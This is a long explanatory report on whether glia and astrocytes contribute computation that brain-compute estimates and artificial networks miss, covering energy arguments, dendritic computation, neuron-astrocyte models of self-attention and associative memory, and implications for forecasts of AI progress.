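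In a 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had asked a more demanding question, which was what it would take to emulate a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who have updated the roadmap, define emulation as matching a brain's internal workings at a chosen level of detail. Depending on that level, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates run from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a model that treats neurons in large groups to 10⁴³ for one that simulates the behaviour of single molecules. They give 10¹⁸ for a network of simple spiking neurons, although the inputs they list multiply to 10¹⁹.

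Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "possible" that an emulation would have to include glia, but expected this to cause only minor problems. If glia process information in fine detail, they wrote, the memory needed to store the emulation would rise at least tenfold. The computation would rise much less, because calcium signals in glia last for seconds and a computer would not have to update them often.

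### Slow waves and fast local signals

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used the same point to argue that glia increase the brain's signalling capacity by only a small factor. Its main example is a 1998 experiment in which Eric Newman and Kathleen Zahs prodded glia in a rat's retina. A wave of calcium spread outwards at 13.8 micrometres per second and grew to about 400 micrometres across, which would have taken about 14 seconds. AI Impacts notes that spikes travel about a million times faster, which is true of an axon that carries them at 14 metres per second. The thinnest axons carry them at perhaps half a metre per second, which is still more than 30,000 times as fast as the wave.

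A wave this slow can't carry a message across the brain in time for a quick decision. But the amount of information glia handle depends on how many parts of them can signal separately and how often each part signals, not on the wave's speed. A wave that crosses hundreds of cells might count as one signal, and a signal that affects only the nearest synapse hardly needs to travel.

Several experiments have found such local signals. In 2011 Aude Panatier and colleagues stimulated single synapses in the hippocampus and saw calcium rise in the neighbouring part of an astrocyte. In 2018 Jillian Stobart and colleagues reported that some astrocyte branches in the mouse cortex responded about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons did. These fast responses mostly did not depend on IP3R2, the calcium channel missing from the mice described earlier. So those mice may have learned the water maze with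 many of their fast astrocyte signals intact.

Misa Arizono and colleagues showed in 2020 where signals like these could arise. Using a microscope that resolves details too small for an ordinary one, they found that the finest astrocyte branches form a mesh of small swellings joined by thin stretches. Calcium could rise in one swelling independently of the others, and most of the synapses they examined had a swelling beside them. An astrocyte may therefore contain thousands of compartments, each able to respond to its own synapse.

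These findings seriously weaken the argument from wave speed, and AI Impacts acknowledges that its estimate of how much information calcium signals carry may be too low. But the findings don't show that astrocytes signal as often as synapses do. A compartment that responds within 120 milliseconds may take a second or more to return to normal, and it can't send a clearly separate signal until then. Many of the signals may also have no effect on neurons. Carlsmith argues that activity inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes what the cell sends to other cells, and it is still unclear how often a local calcium signal makes an astrocyte release anything.

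### One cell or thousands of compartments

The choice of unit makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose first that each glial cell acts as a whole, and that each of 10¹¹ glia signals once every ten seconds:

10¹¹ cells × 0.1 signals per second = 10¹⁰ signals per second

This is generous, because there are probably fewer than 8.5 × 10¹⁰ glia and only 20 to 40 percent of them are astrocytes. Now suppose instead that there is one independent astrocyte compartment at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, signalling at the same rate:

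10¹⁴ compartments × 0.1 signals per second = 10¹³ signals per second

| What signals | Number | Signals per second, each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole glial cells | 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 10¹⁰ |
| Astrocyte compartments | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Synapses, low estimate | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 10¹³ |
| Synapses, high estimate | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ |

Glia add at most a tenth of a percent to the traffic at synapses if each whole cell counts as one unit, but they might double it if each compartment within a cell does. If every synapse has one compartment, the percentage increase depends only on how often compartments signal relative to how often synapses receive spikes. Compartments that signal 0.1 times a second add 100 percent to the traffic at synapses that receive 0.1 spikes a second, and 10 percent at synapses that receive one spike a second.

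The rate of 0.1 is only an assumption, and so is the idea that a calcium signal takes as much arithmetic to imitate as a spike. An astrocyte compartment may respond to its surroundings all the time, in which case a computer would have to keep updating it even when nothing much was happening. Ten updates a second should be enough to follow a response that takes 120 milliseconds to begin. At 10 FLOP per update:

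10¹⁴ compartments × 10 updates per second × 10 FLOP = 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

This is ten times Carlsmith's central estimate for the whole brain, but within his range. If there were 10¹⁵ compartments and each update took 100 FLOP, the total would be 10¹⁸, ten times the top of his range. So anyone who says that glia can at most double the brain's computation is assuming that a simple model of each compartment is good enough. Nobody has shown whether it is or whether a complicated one is necessary.

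Counting synapses more than once can also produce a huge number. If a quarter of 10¹¹ glia are astrocytes and each reaches 2 million synapses, the total is 5 × 10¹⁶, at least 50 times as many synapses as the brain contains. The total is too high because 2 million is a maximum and neighbouring astrocytes share many of their synapses.

Carlsmith considers several of these findings about fast, local signals and still expects glia to add relatively little. He reasons that if the average glial cell took as much computation to imitate as the average neuron, including glia would probably increase the total by less than a factor of two. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording also suggested a factor of two, but told him that the estimates are likely to be wrong by many orders of magnitude anyway. Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, told him that glia are very important in disease but not in the brain's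 computation.

### What the brain's energy use shows

Energy use is the other main argument against a large role for glia. According to one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, and neurons use 96 percent of the energy consumed in the grey matter of the human cortex. AI Impacts argues that if glia could do as much computing as neurons for so little energy, evolution would probably have filled the brain with glia.

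Physics alone allows glia to do an enormous amount of computation with their share. Erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

minimum energy = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at that minimum. If glia use 4 percent of that power, they could still erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

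Real cells come nowhere near this limit. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy for each bit they handle. If glia are equally inefficient, their 4 percent of the energy would support between 3 × 10¹² and 3 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, roughly comparable to the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second. So the energy argument works only if glia and neurons are about equally efficient.

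Glia may use less energy per computation than neurons do. Neurons spend much of their energy pumping ions back across their membranes after sending spikes down long axons, whereas a local calcium signal in a glial cell may travel only a micrometre or so. Similarly, a computer chip can use far more energy fetching a number from distant memory than multiplying it. Even if glia are more efficient, evolution couldn't have saved energy simply by replacing neurons with them, because glia can't send fast messages over long distances. AI Impacts fairly calls its energy argument only mild evidence.

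### Computation hidden inside neurons

A neuron may also do far more than add up its inputs. Its dendrites can produce small spikes of their own, so inputs that arrive together on one branch may have a larger effect than the same inputs spread over several. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who found that an artificial network needed at least two layers to imitate a single pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex. The first layer represented the branches and the second the cell body.

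In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. They needed networks of five to eight layers. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which let current into a dendrite only if glutamate is present and the voltage there is already high enough. When they removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

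Carlsmith worked from an earlier version of the study, in which the network had seven layers. He calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. The total for 10¹¹ neurons would be 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, which is 2 million times his central estimate for the brain and far more than even a generous allowance for glia.

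That total is almost certainly too high. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex reduces the total to about 3 × 10²⁰, and many of those neurons are simpler than the one Beniaguev's group studied. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller network might also predict that neuron's behavior. And a network that can predict a neuron may do much more computation than the neuron does. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't necessarily do whatever a supercomputer can.

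Dario Amodei, who was advising the organisation that published Carlsmith's report, suggested a reason to expect a much smaller number. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input goes to only one branch. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes 1 FLOP, and applying a function like the f in an artificial neuron takes 10. Without branches, the neuron takes 1,010 FLOP. If it has ten branches, and each adds up 100 inputs and applies its own function, the total is:

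10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

Even giving every input its own branch would raise the computation required only about tenfold. The increase could be a hundredfold or more if a computer has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, and that would weaken the argument. The estimate also assumes that the branches are fairly simple, which Beniaguev's result puts in doubt.

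Human neurons may have an advantage over those of rodents here. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, simulations suggest that one type of human neuron can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat. One of its dendrites can also respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single artificial neuron can't do this, because if each input is enough to switch it on, both together will switch it on more strongly. But a small network can. With the same f as before, which turns negative totals into zero:

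output = f(x₁ + x₂) − 2f(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 1. If both are 1, the output is 2 − 2, or 0. So even where one biological neuron does something that one artificial neuron can't, an artificial network may just need three units instead of one.

Neurons are therefore a better candidate than glia for any computation that the standard estimates of the brain miss. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has raised the possibility that neurons may do more computation than those estimates allow. The evidence for this is also uncertain, but it is compatible with an underestimate of a million times or more, whereas plausible assumptions about astrocytes usually multiply the estimate by between 1 and about 10.

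### Turning a missing factor into years

If the brain does ten times as much computation as researchers think, a machine that has to match it needs ten times as much too. How long that delays AI depends on how fast the available computation grows. If the estimate is too low by a factor F, and the computation available for training AI multiplies by g each year, the delay is:

years = log F / log g

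| Factor missing from the estimate | Delay if compute grows 5× a year | Delay if compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 10 years |
| 2,000,000 | 9 years | 21 years |

Even if glia do nine times as much computation as neurons, counting them adds only about 17 months to a forecast that assumes computing power grows fivefold a year. Training compute for the largest AI models grew at roughly that pace for more than a decade, but partly because companies kept spending more, and spending can't keep multiplying forever. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom considered only improvements in what a fixed budget could buy and estimated that each extra factor of ten would add about five years. At that rate, a factor of 1,000 would take about 15 years.

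The calculation also assumes that a machine needs as much computation as the brain uses, and that more computation will make up the difference. The second assumption fails if AI lacks a kind of operation. A network that discards each input before it receives the next can't count how many times something has happened, however many units it has. But if an engineer connects one unit's output back to its input, the network can keep a running total, which takes about two extra FLOP per step. F is barely above 1 in this example, so the formula gives almost no delay, but the real delay would be however long it took someone to think of the connection.

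The essay *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explores a larger version of this problem. It supposes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence depends on a learning procedure fundamentally different from those of today's networks, and that nobody has yet worked it out. It then considers an estimate by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, of how much computation a human brain does while growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

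10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

That would have cost about 10 million dollars in 2019, and the example network at the start of this report, with 100 billion weights, takes six times as much. Cotra allowed for computers needing about 1,000 times more computation than the brain, and other researchers doubt that biology is a good guide to forecasting AI. But nobody can run a procedure they haven't discovered, however many computers they have. The essay suggests that once somebody discovers it, training a powerful system with it might be surprisingly cheap.

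It might even take less computation than the brain uses, because a computer could carry out the procedure directly instead of simulating the cells. The essay gives the example of a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a regular rhythm. A programmer could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or write one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

Simulating the astrocytes that make a zebrafish give up would mean tracking several chemicals in many cells, while a robot could do the same thing by counting failed attempts. If glia contribute something to human reasoning that AI lacks, the computation needed for a faithful simulation is a poor guide to how much a machine would need to do the same job. To estimate that, researchers need a specific proposal for what astrocytes compute.

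## Mathematical models that give astrocytes a computation

A few researchers have written equations for what astrocytes might compute. The best-known proposals come from Leo Kozachkov and Dmitry Krotov, who worked on them at MIT and IBM. In 2023 they and a colleague described how astrocytes could help a brain carry out self-attention, the central operation of the transformer. In 2025 they described how an astrocyte could store memories. With the equations, one can check what the astrocyte contributes and whether ordinary artificial neurons could do the same job. Artificial neurons could do it in both cases, though storing memories without an astrocyte takes many more units.

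### Self-attention in numbers

A transformer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value, by multiplying it by weights learned in training. To process one token, the network compares that token's query, q, with the key of every token (k₁, k₂ and so on) to work out how relevant each one is. Then it averages the values (v₁, v₂ and so on), giving more weight to the relevant tokens:

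weight of token i = exp(kᵢ · q) / [exp(k₁ · q) + exp(k₂ · q) + …]

output = (weight of token 1 × v₁) + (weight of token 2 × v₂) + …

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the score k · q. Applying exp(x), which is about 2.718 raised to the power x, makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. Engineers call these last two steps softmax.

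In the sentence about the trophy that did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big, suppose that the query for "it" is (2, 1). The keys and values below are invented, and only three words take part:

| Word | Key | Score, k · q | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trophy | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 |
| suitcase | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 4 |
| fit | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

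The output is 0.665 × 10 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 0, or about 7.63, and most of it comes from "trophy". In a real transformer the lists are much longer, and the network usually divides the scores by a constant first.

This calculation is awkward for a brain because a listener hears one word at a time, while the formula uses all the keys at once. The sum in the denominator also has to reach every synapse that contributes to the output, but a synapse normally has information only about the two neurons it joins.

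### A circuit that writes and then reads

Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, get around both problems with a piece of mathematics that AI engineers had already used to make transformers cheaper. They choose a function φ that turns a short list of numbers into a long one, such that φ(k) · φ(q) is close to exp(k · q). The output then becomes:

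output ≈ [v₁ φ(k₁) + v₂ φ(k₂) + …] · φ(q) / {[φ(k₁) + φ(k₂) + …] · φ(q)}

The query now appears outside both square brackets, so a circuit can add up the terms inside them before the query arrives. It needs only two running totals, H for the bracket in the numerator and g for the one in the denominator.

The circuit has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer of neurons, and an astrocyte wraps the synapses between the last two. It first goes through a writing phase, perhaps set off by the release of a chemical such as acetylcholine, in which it takes in the tokens one by one:

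1. A token arrives. The hidden neurons' activity represents φ(k) and the output neurons' activity represents v.
2. Each synapse between the two layers changes in proportion to the activity of both its neurons, as in Hebb's rule. This adds the token to H.
3. Each hidden neuron's connection to the astrocyte strengthens in proportion to that neuron's activity. This adds the token to g.

In the reading phase, the circuit uses these totals:

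4. The circuit switches from writing to reading, and the hidden neurons' activity now represents φ(q).
5. Calcium in the astrocyte rises to a level that represents g · φ(q), the bottom of the fraction.
6. The astrocyte divides the strength of all its synapses by that level.

With the numbers from the table, the neurons would supply 7.39 × 10 + 2.72 × 4, or about 84.8, and the astrocyte would supply 11.1. Dividing the first by the second gives 7.63 again. So in this model the astrocyte keeps one total and divides by it.

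To check the mathematics, Kozachkov and colleagues took weights from the first block of ALBERT, a small language model that other researchers had trained. They put these weights into two neuron-astrocyte networks, one with 1,000 hidden neurons and one with 100,000, and fed in the abstract of their own paper. With enough hidden neurons, the simulated astrocyte's response closely followed the totals that ALBERT calculates. In a separate check, a hidden layer five to ten times as wide as the list of numbers for each token was enough to make the outputs very similar. The neuron-astrocyte networks did not learn to use language themselves. Their weights came from training ALBERT by backpropagation, and the neuron-astrocyte model doesn't explain how a brain would find them.

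### What the biology has to provide

Some of the circuit's requirements are realistic. Most synapses have an astrocyte branch beside them, and experimenters have seen astrocytes in the hypothalamus scale the synapses they wrap by a common factor. Other requirements are more doubtful. Calcium in each branch has to rise in proportion to the activity of nearby neurons, and the branches then have to even out their calcium so that every synapse is divided by the same number. In a mesh of compartments that signal independently, like the one described earlier, calcium would stay uneven.

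Speed is a bigger difficulty. A person listening to speech hears two or three words a second, and the circuit has to change its synapses for each one. In experiments, the kind of change it uses between neurons takes from hundreds of milliseconds to tens of minutes. When the paper appeared, nobody had observed the connection from a neuron to an astrocyte changing in less than a second, though this may be because calcium is hard to measure that quickly. The evidence that astrocytes can perform division also comes from a slow process. Kozachkov and colleagues cite TNFα, the signalling molecule from the experiments on mice with human glia, which astrocytes use to strengthen synapses when neurons are too quiet and weaken them when neurons are too active. That adjustment usually takes hours or days, but the circuit needs a new one for every query.

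Kozachkov's group also found that the circuit doesn't need an astrocyte. An inhibitory neuron can keep the same total and do the same division, without changing the rest of the circuit or its output, if its synapses sit close to those from the hidden layer and let current leak away there. The group prefers astrocytes because neuroscientists disagree about whether this kind of inhibition really divides, and because a slow cell is well suited to holding a total over the length of a sentence. These are reasonable grounds for a guess about the brain, but they don't show that artificial neurons would struggle with this computation, because a computer can divide.

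There are other ways to map a transformer onto a brain. *The neuroscience of transformers* agrees that synapses wrapped by astrocytes can "in principle" carry out self-attention, but treats this as an alternative to its own proposal about the cortex. Kozachkov's group designed its circuit to match a transformer, so the match is not evidence that any brain contains one.

### Memories as valleys

The 2025 model concerns associative memory, the ability to recover a whole memory from part of it, as when a few notes bring back a song. The standard model of this is the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. It has N neurons, each of which is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern of ons and offs. To store several memories, the network sets the weight between neurons i and j according to how often they agree:

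Wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (sum over memories of ξᵢ ξⱼ)

Here ξᵢ is the state of neuron i in a given memory. To recall a memory, the network starts from a damaged version and updates its neurons one at a time. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For example, suppose a network of four neurons has stored only (+1, +1, −1, −1) and starts from (+1, +1, −1, +1). The first three neurons all push the fourth towards −1, so it switches, which restores the memory.

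Hopfield showed that every update lowers a quantity he called the energy, or leaves it unchanged. Apart from constants, the energy is:

E = −(sum over memories of m²)

The overlap m is the number of neurons that match a memory minus the number that don't. The energy is like a landscape in which each memory is a valley, and recall is like a ball rolling into the nearest one. If the network stores too many memories, the valleys merge and the ball comes to rest in places that match no stored memory. For random memories, this happens at about 0.14 × N, where N is the number of neurons, so 1,000 neurons can hold about 140 memories.

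In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield found that replacing m² with a higher power, such as m⁴, lets a network store far more memories. They called such networks dense associative memories. Suppose 90 of 100 neurons match the right memory, for an overlap of 80, while an unrelated memory has an overlap of 10. In a Hopfield network the right memory pushes each neuron 8 times as hard as the unrelated one does. With m⁴ the push grows with the cube of the overlap, so the right memory pushes 8³, or 512, times as hard. The number of memories an m⁴ network can hold grows roughly as N³.

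But m⁴ is hard to build out of neurons, because expanding it gives products of four neurons' activities, and a synapse joins only two neurons.

### An astrocyte that joins four neurons

In *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov (2025) propose that an astrocyte supplies the missing connection. Their model has three kinds of variable: the activity of each neuron, φᵢ, the strength of each synapse, gᵢⱼ, and the calcium signal in the astrocyte branch at each synapse, ψᵢⱼ. Each branch can pass calcium or some other molecule to the other branches. The number Tᵢⱼₖₗ measures how strongly the branch at the synapse between neurons k and l affects the branch at the synapse between neurons i and j.

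The energy has six parts. Three depend on neurons, synapses and branches separately. The other three describe how they interact:

interaction energy = −½ Σ gᵢⱼ φᵢ φⱼ − ½ Σ ψᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ − ¼ Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ ψᵢⱼ ψₖₗ

The first term links neurons through synapses, the second links synapses to astrocyte branches, and the third links the branches to each other. Under certain conditions, including that any two branches influence each other equally, the total energy can only fall, so the network always settles into a valley.

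To see what the astrocyte adds, Kozachkov's group worked out where the synapses and branches come to rest for a given pattern of neural activity. In the simplest case, the strength of each synapse becomes:

gᵢⱼ = Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φₖ φₗ

So the connection between neurons i and j depends on what neurons k and l are doing, even if they are at the far end of the astrocyte's territory. Putting this back into the energy leaves a term with the product φᵢ φⱼ φₖ φₗ, which is the four-neuron connection that a dense associative memory requires. The memories themselves are in T, the table of influences between branches:

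Tᵢⱼₖₗ = sum over memories of ξᵢ ξⱼ ξₖ ξₗ

If this is right, part of what a person remembers is stored in the machinery that moves molecules inside astrocytes, not only in synapses.

The claim about capacity depends on which units are counted. N neurons have up to N² synapses and N² astrocyte branches, so a large network has roughly N² units in total, up to a constant factor. Since it holds about N³ memories, the number of memories per unit grows in proportion to N. Krotov and Hopfield had earlier built a dense associative memory from neurons alone by adding hidden neurons, and in that version the number of memories per unit stays constant as the network grows.

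This count leaves out the connections between branches, and the advantage disappears when one includes them. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 1,000 main neurons compares like this:

| | With an astrocyte | With hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Units | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| Connections | 10¹² | 10¹² |

A billion memories of 1,000 bits each contain 10¹² bits, which the network has to store somewhere. The astrocyte version stores them in connections inside one cell. This could benefit an animal if such connections take fewer resources than neurons, but a computer has to store every connection as a number either way.

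It is also hard to see how an astrocyte could have that many connections. Each of its million branches would need a separate, adjustable influence on each of the others, but calcium spreading by diffusion alone would mostly affect neighbouring branches. Kozachkov and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that if each branch connects to only r others, the network can store roughly r × N memories. With ten connections per branch, 1,000 neurons could store about 10,000 memories, and capacity would grow only in proportion to N, as it does in a Hopfield network.

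### Simulations and predictions

Kozachkov's group ran two computer experiments with images. In the first, they stored 25 small pictures, each compressed to 768 binary numbers, and showed the network recovering four of them. A Hopfield network with 768 neurons can hold about 100 random patterns, so 25 memories are too few to test the claim about capacity.

The second experiment in *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2023, preprint) used backpropagation to train a network of 12,288 neurons to fill in square patches covering roughly 40 percent of each picture. The network learned from 5,000 images. To make this manageable, all the astrocyte branches at one neuron's outgoing synapses shared a single calcium level, which reduced about 151 million branch variables to 12,288. The network learned to restore pictures, which shows that it can work without the strict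 symmetry in the equations. But its astrocyte is much simpler than the one in the theory, and the reported results don't show that a network without an astrocyte would have done worse.

That simplified version uses a table of influences with one entry per pair of neurons instead of one per pair of synapses, so it loses most of the four-neuron connections that gave the theory its large capacity.

Both models make predictions about living tissue, which Kozachkov's group left for others to test. The 2025 model predicts that animals will be much worse at recalling memories if researchers stop calcium from spreading inside astrocytes. Kozachkov told Brodsky that he would like experimentalists to make "a serious effort to disconfirm" this model. For the 2023 model, the group suggests training a transformer and an animal on the same memory task, then silencing astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus.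 If hippocampal activity still resembles the transformer's as closely as it did before the silencing, that would count against the model.

The mice without the calcium channel IP3R2 had normal memory after a day or two, which is some evidence against a theory in which recall depends on calcium in astrocytes. This comes fairly close to a test of the theory, but removing a channel that releases calcium does not necessarily stop calcium from spreading. The theory also allows a different molecule to carry the signal, so a negative result with calcium alone would not refute it.

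### Attention from competition

In both of Kozachkov's models, the designers choose the arrangement that produces self-attention. Vivet and Arenas (2026), in *Emergent Self-Attention from Astrocyte-Gated Associative Memory Dynamics*, wanted the softmax weights to arise from competition instead. They start with a Hopfield network and give each stored memory a gain, p, which stands for how much astrocytes strengthen the synapses that support that memory. The gains always add up to 1, so one memory can gain only at the expense of others. They change according to an equation borrowed from models of evolution:

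rate of change of p = p × (F − average F)

F is a memory's fitness, which is its match with the current activity, f, minus T × log p. A memory whose fitness is above average increases its share. The log term penalises large shares, so no memory takes everything, and T sets how strong the penalty is. When the gains stop changing, each one equals:

p = exp(f/T) / (sum over memories of exp(f/T))

This is the softmax formula again, with memories in place of tokens. The resemblance to a transformer is only partial, because f uses the square of the overlap. With the plain overlap, the network would produce the standard attention output, but Vivet and Arenas only mention that version and don't analyse it.

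They compared their network with a Hopfield network and with the 2025 astrocyte model. Each had 20 neurons and stored between 2 and 200 random patterns, and they repeated every condition 50 times. Their network made fewer errors on average throughout, and its advantage was largest when it stored many patterns. However, to calculate its gains, the model has to compare the current activity with every stored pattern separately, and a program with the same list of patterns could just pick the closest one. Storing 200 patterns also takes 4,000 numbers, whereas a Hopfield network of that size has 400 weights.

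Timing is also a problem. In another set of simulations, with 30 neurons and 100 patterns, the network did well when the gains adapted quickly. When the neurons changed much faster than the gains, they settled into a wrong memory before the astrocytes could respond, and the gains then reinforced the mistake. Real neurons are usually much faster than astrocytes, so the model works worse when its timing is closer to the brain's.

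### Networks that engineers have built

Other researchers have put astrocyte-like parts into networks and trained them on practical tasks. Mia, Bal and Sengupta (2023), in *Delving Deeper Into Astromorphic Transformers*, extended the 2023 circuit in two main ways. The simulated astrocyte's calcium response levels off as neurons become more active, and its slow signals represent how far apart tokens are. They compared the result with an ordinary transformer on three tasks:

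| Task | Size | Ordinary transformer | Astrocyte version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | 1 layer | 88.9% correct | 88.7% correct |
| What is in a small picture? (CIFAR10) | 8 layers | 97.4% correct | 97.0% correct |
| Predict the next token (WikiText-2) | 1 layer | perplexity 73.4 | perplexity 33.8 |

On the first two tasks the astrocyte version did slightly worse. On the third, its perplexity was 33.8, less than half the ordinary transformer's 73.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for each token, so lower is better. But the ordinary transformer was a weak baseline, since an older type of network in the same comparison scored 58.8. The paper's equations also add up information from every token in the sequence, including later ones. If the researchers used them unchanged for this task, the network had information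 about the tokens it was supposed to predict, which could produce a low perplexity without any help from astrocytes. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

The astrocyte version also learned faster than a version without the two additions, reaching 85 percent on the film reviews after about 16 passes through the data instead of 54. But one of the additions, information about the distance between tokens, came from methods engineers already used in transformers for images. Mia and colleagues reinterpreted it as something an astrocyte might do.

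Slow units may be more useful for long inputs. *RMAAT* (2026) describes a transformer with an astrocyte-inspired memory that carries compressed information from one part of the input to the next. It reports competitive performance and lower memory use on Long Range Arena, a set of tests with inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens. *Astrocyte Biocomputing* (2026) reviews work on other kinds of network. In one study, slow astrocyte-like units could not perform the task alone, and a balance of these units and neurons worked best. In another, an astrocyte-inspired method made changes in data from engines and water plants easier to detect.

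All of these networks are much smaller than current language models, and nobody seems to have published a test of astrocyte-like units at that scale. WikiText-2 contains about two million words, while the example network at the start of this report trained on 10 trillion tokens, about five million times as much. Many changes that help small transformers stop helping in large ones. Astrocyte-like units might be an exception, but so far there is little reason to expect that.

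### If astrocytes do implement attention

If future experiments confirm the 2023 model and show that astrocytes help the brain carry out self-attention, that would be a major discovery and would strongly support the claim that glia influence thinking. It might even show that human reasoning needs them. But it would weaken the argument that AI lacks an equivalent it needs, because transformers have had self-attention since 2017.

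If every entry of T in the 2025 model from Kozachkov's group is 1, so that all the branches influence each other equally, the network's output approximates self-attention. Other researchers have shown that one step of recall in a closely related type of dense associative memory is mathematically the same as self-attention. So a transformer already has a similar kind of recall too, at least for the text in its input.

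The models suggest one practical difference, in memory use. An ordinary transformer keeps the key and value of every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. The neuron-astrocyte circuit keeps only H and g, which stay the same size, and this could save a lot of memory. However, engineers had already published transformers that work this way by 2020, and storing a long text in a fixed amount of memory tends to lose detail. In the film-review test, the version closest to the 2023 circuit got 88.4 percent right, half a percentage point less than the ordinary transformer.

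### A fish's tally in one artificial unit

The zebrafish that give up swimming are a better test of whether artificial neurons can replace astrocytes, because experiments have shown what those astrocytes do. The calcium in them builds up with each failed swim and drains away over time, which one can write as a leaky sum with a threshold:

new c = 0.9 × c + x

give up if c is greater than 4

Here c is the calcium level, and x is 1 if the latest attempt failed and 0 otherwise. The values 0.9 and 4 are illustrative, not measured. After five failures in a row, c reaches about 4.1 and the fish gives up. If only one attempt in four fails, c never rises above about 2.9 and the fish keeps swimming.

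A common type of artificial unit can do the same thing. Rodriguez-Garcia, Mei and Ramaswamy (2024), in *Enhancing learning in spiking neural networks through neuronal heterogeneity and neuromodulatory signaling*, list it among the standard models. The unit has an internal state, r, which changes with its input and otherwise drifts back to a resting level:

τ × (rate of change of r) = −r + wx + b

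output = f(r)

With τ = 10, w = 10 and b = −4, and one update per attempt, this becomes:

new r = 0.9 × r + x − 0.4

Let r start at −4, and let f turn negative numbers into zero, as before. Then r is always exactly c − 4, so the output is above zero only when c is above the threshold:

| Failures in a row | Calcium level, c | Unit's state, r | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
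| 2 | 1.90 | −2.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | −1.29 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.44 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The output can then switch off the units that control swimming. A real fish also stays passive for tens of seconds, and modeling that would require a second unit that stays on for a while after the first triggers it. *A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) proposes a model that combines neurons and astrocytes for a related task, but a simple tally like this one doesn't require two kinds of cell.

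The example doesn't show that a substitute always takes few resources. If an astrocyte keeps a separate tally in each of thousands of compartments, a network may need thousands of units to copy it. The astrocyte might also use less energy than any chip doing the same work.

It also doesn't show that a network would learn the tally by itself, because the weights here were chosen by hand. Backpropagation has to calculate how much an early event contributed to a later error, and that gets harder as the event's effect fades. With a leak of 0.9, a failure 50 steps ago retains only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent, of its original effect. Engineers have often dealt with this by adding units whose activity decays more slowly. Astrocytes could help in the same way, by making some things easier to learn without computing anything that neurons can't.

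Finally, astrocytes may do things that matter for reasoning and that no experiment has yet revealed, and nobody can work an example like this for a function that hasn't been described. A large enough network could probably still approximate such a function, but nobody can say how large it would have to be. None of the models described here identifies anything astrocytes do that ordinary units can't learn, or could copy only in an impractically large network.

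## What AI systems have achieved without a new biological ingredient

As far as outsiders can tell, the networks behind today's leading AI systems contain nothing that engineers copied from glia. Their abilities therefore test the claim that machines won't reason like people until somebody works out what glia do. In 2020 the best language models could write plausible paragraphs but often got simple sums wrong. By September 2026 the best models had solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems that experts had written to be too hard for AI. Much of this improvement came from more computation and data, and some came from new ideas about how to build and train networks, though it is hard to say how much.

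### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers score its predictions by their loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

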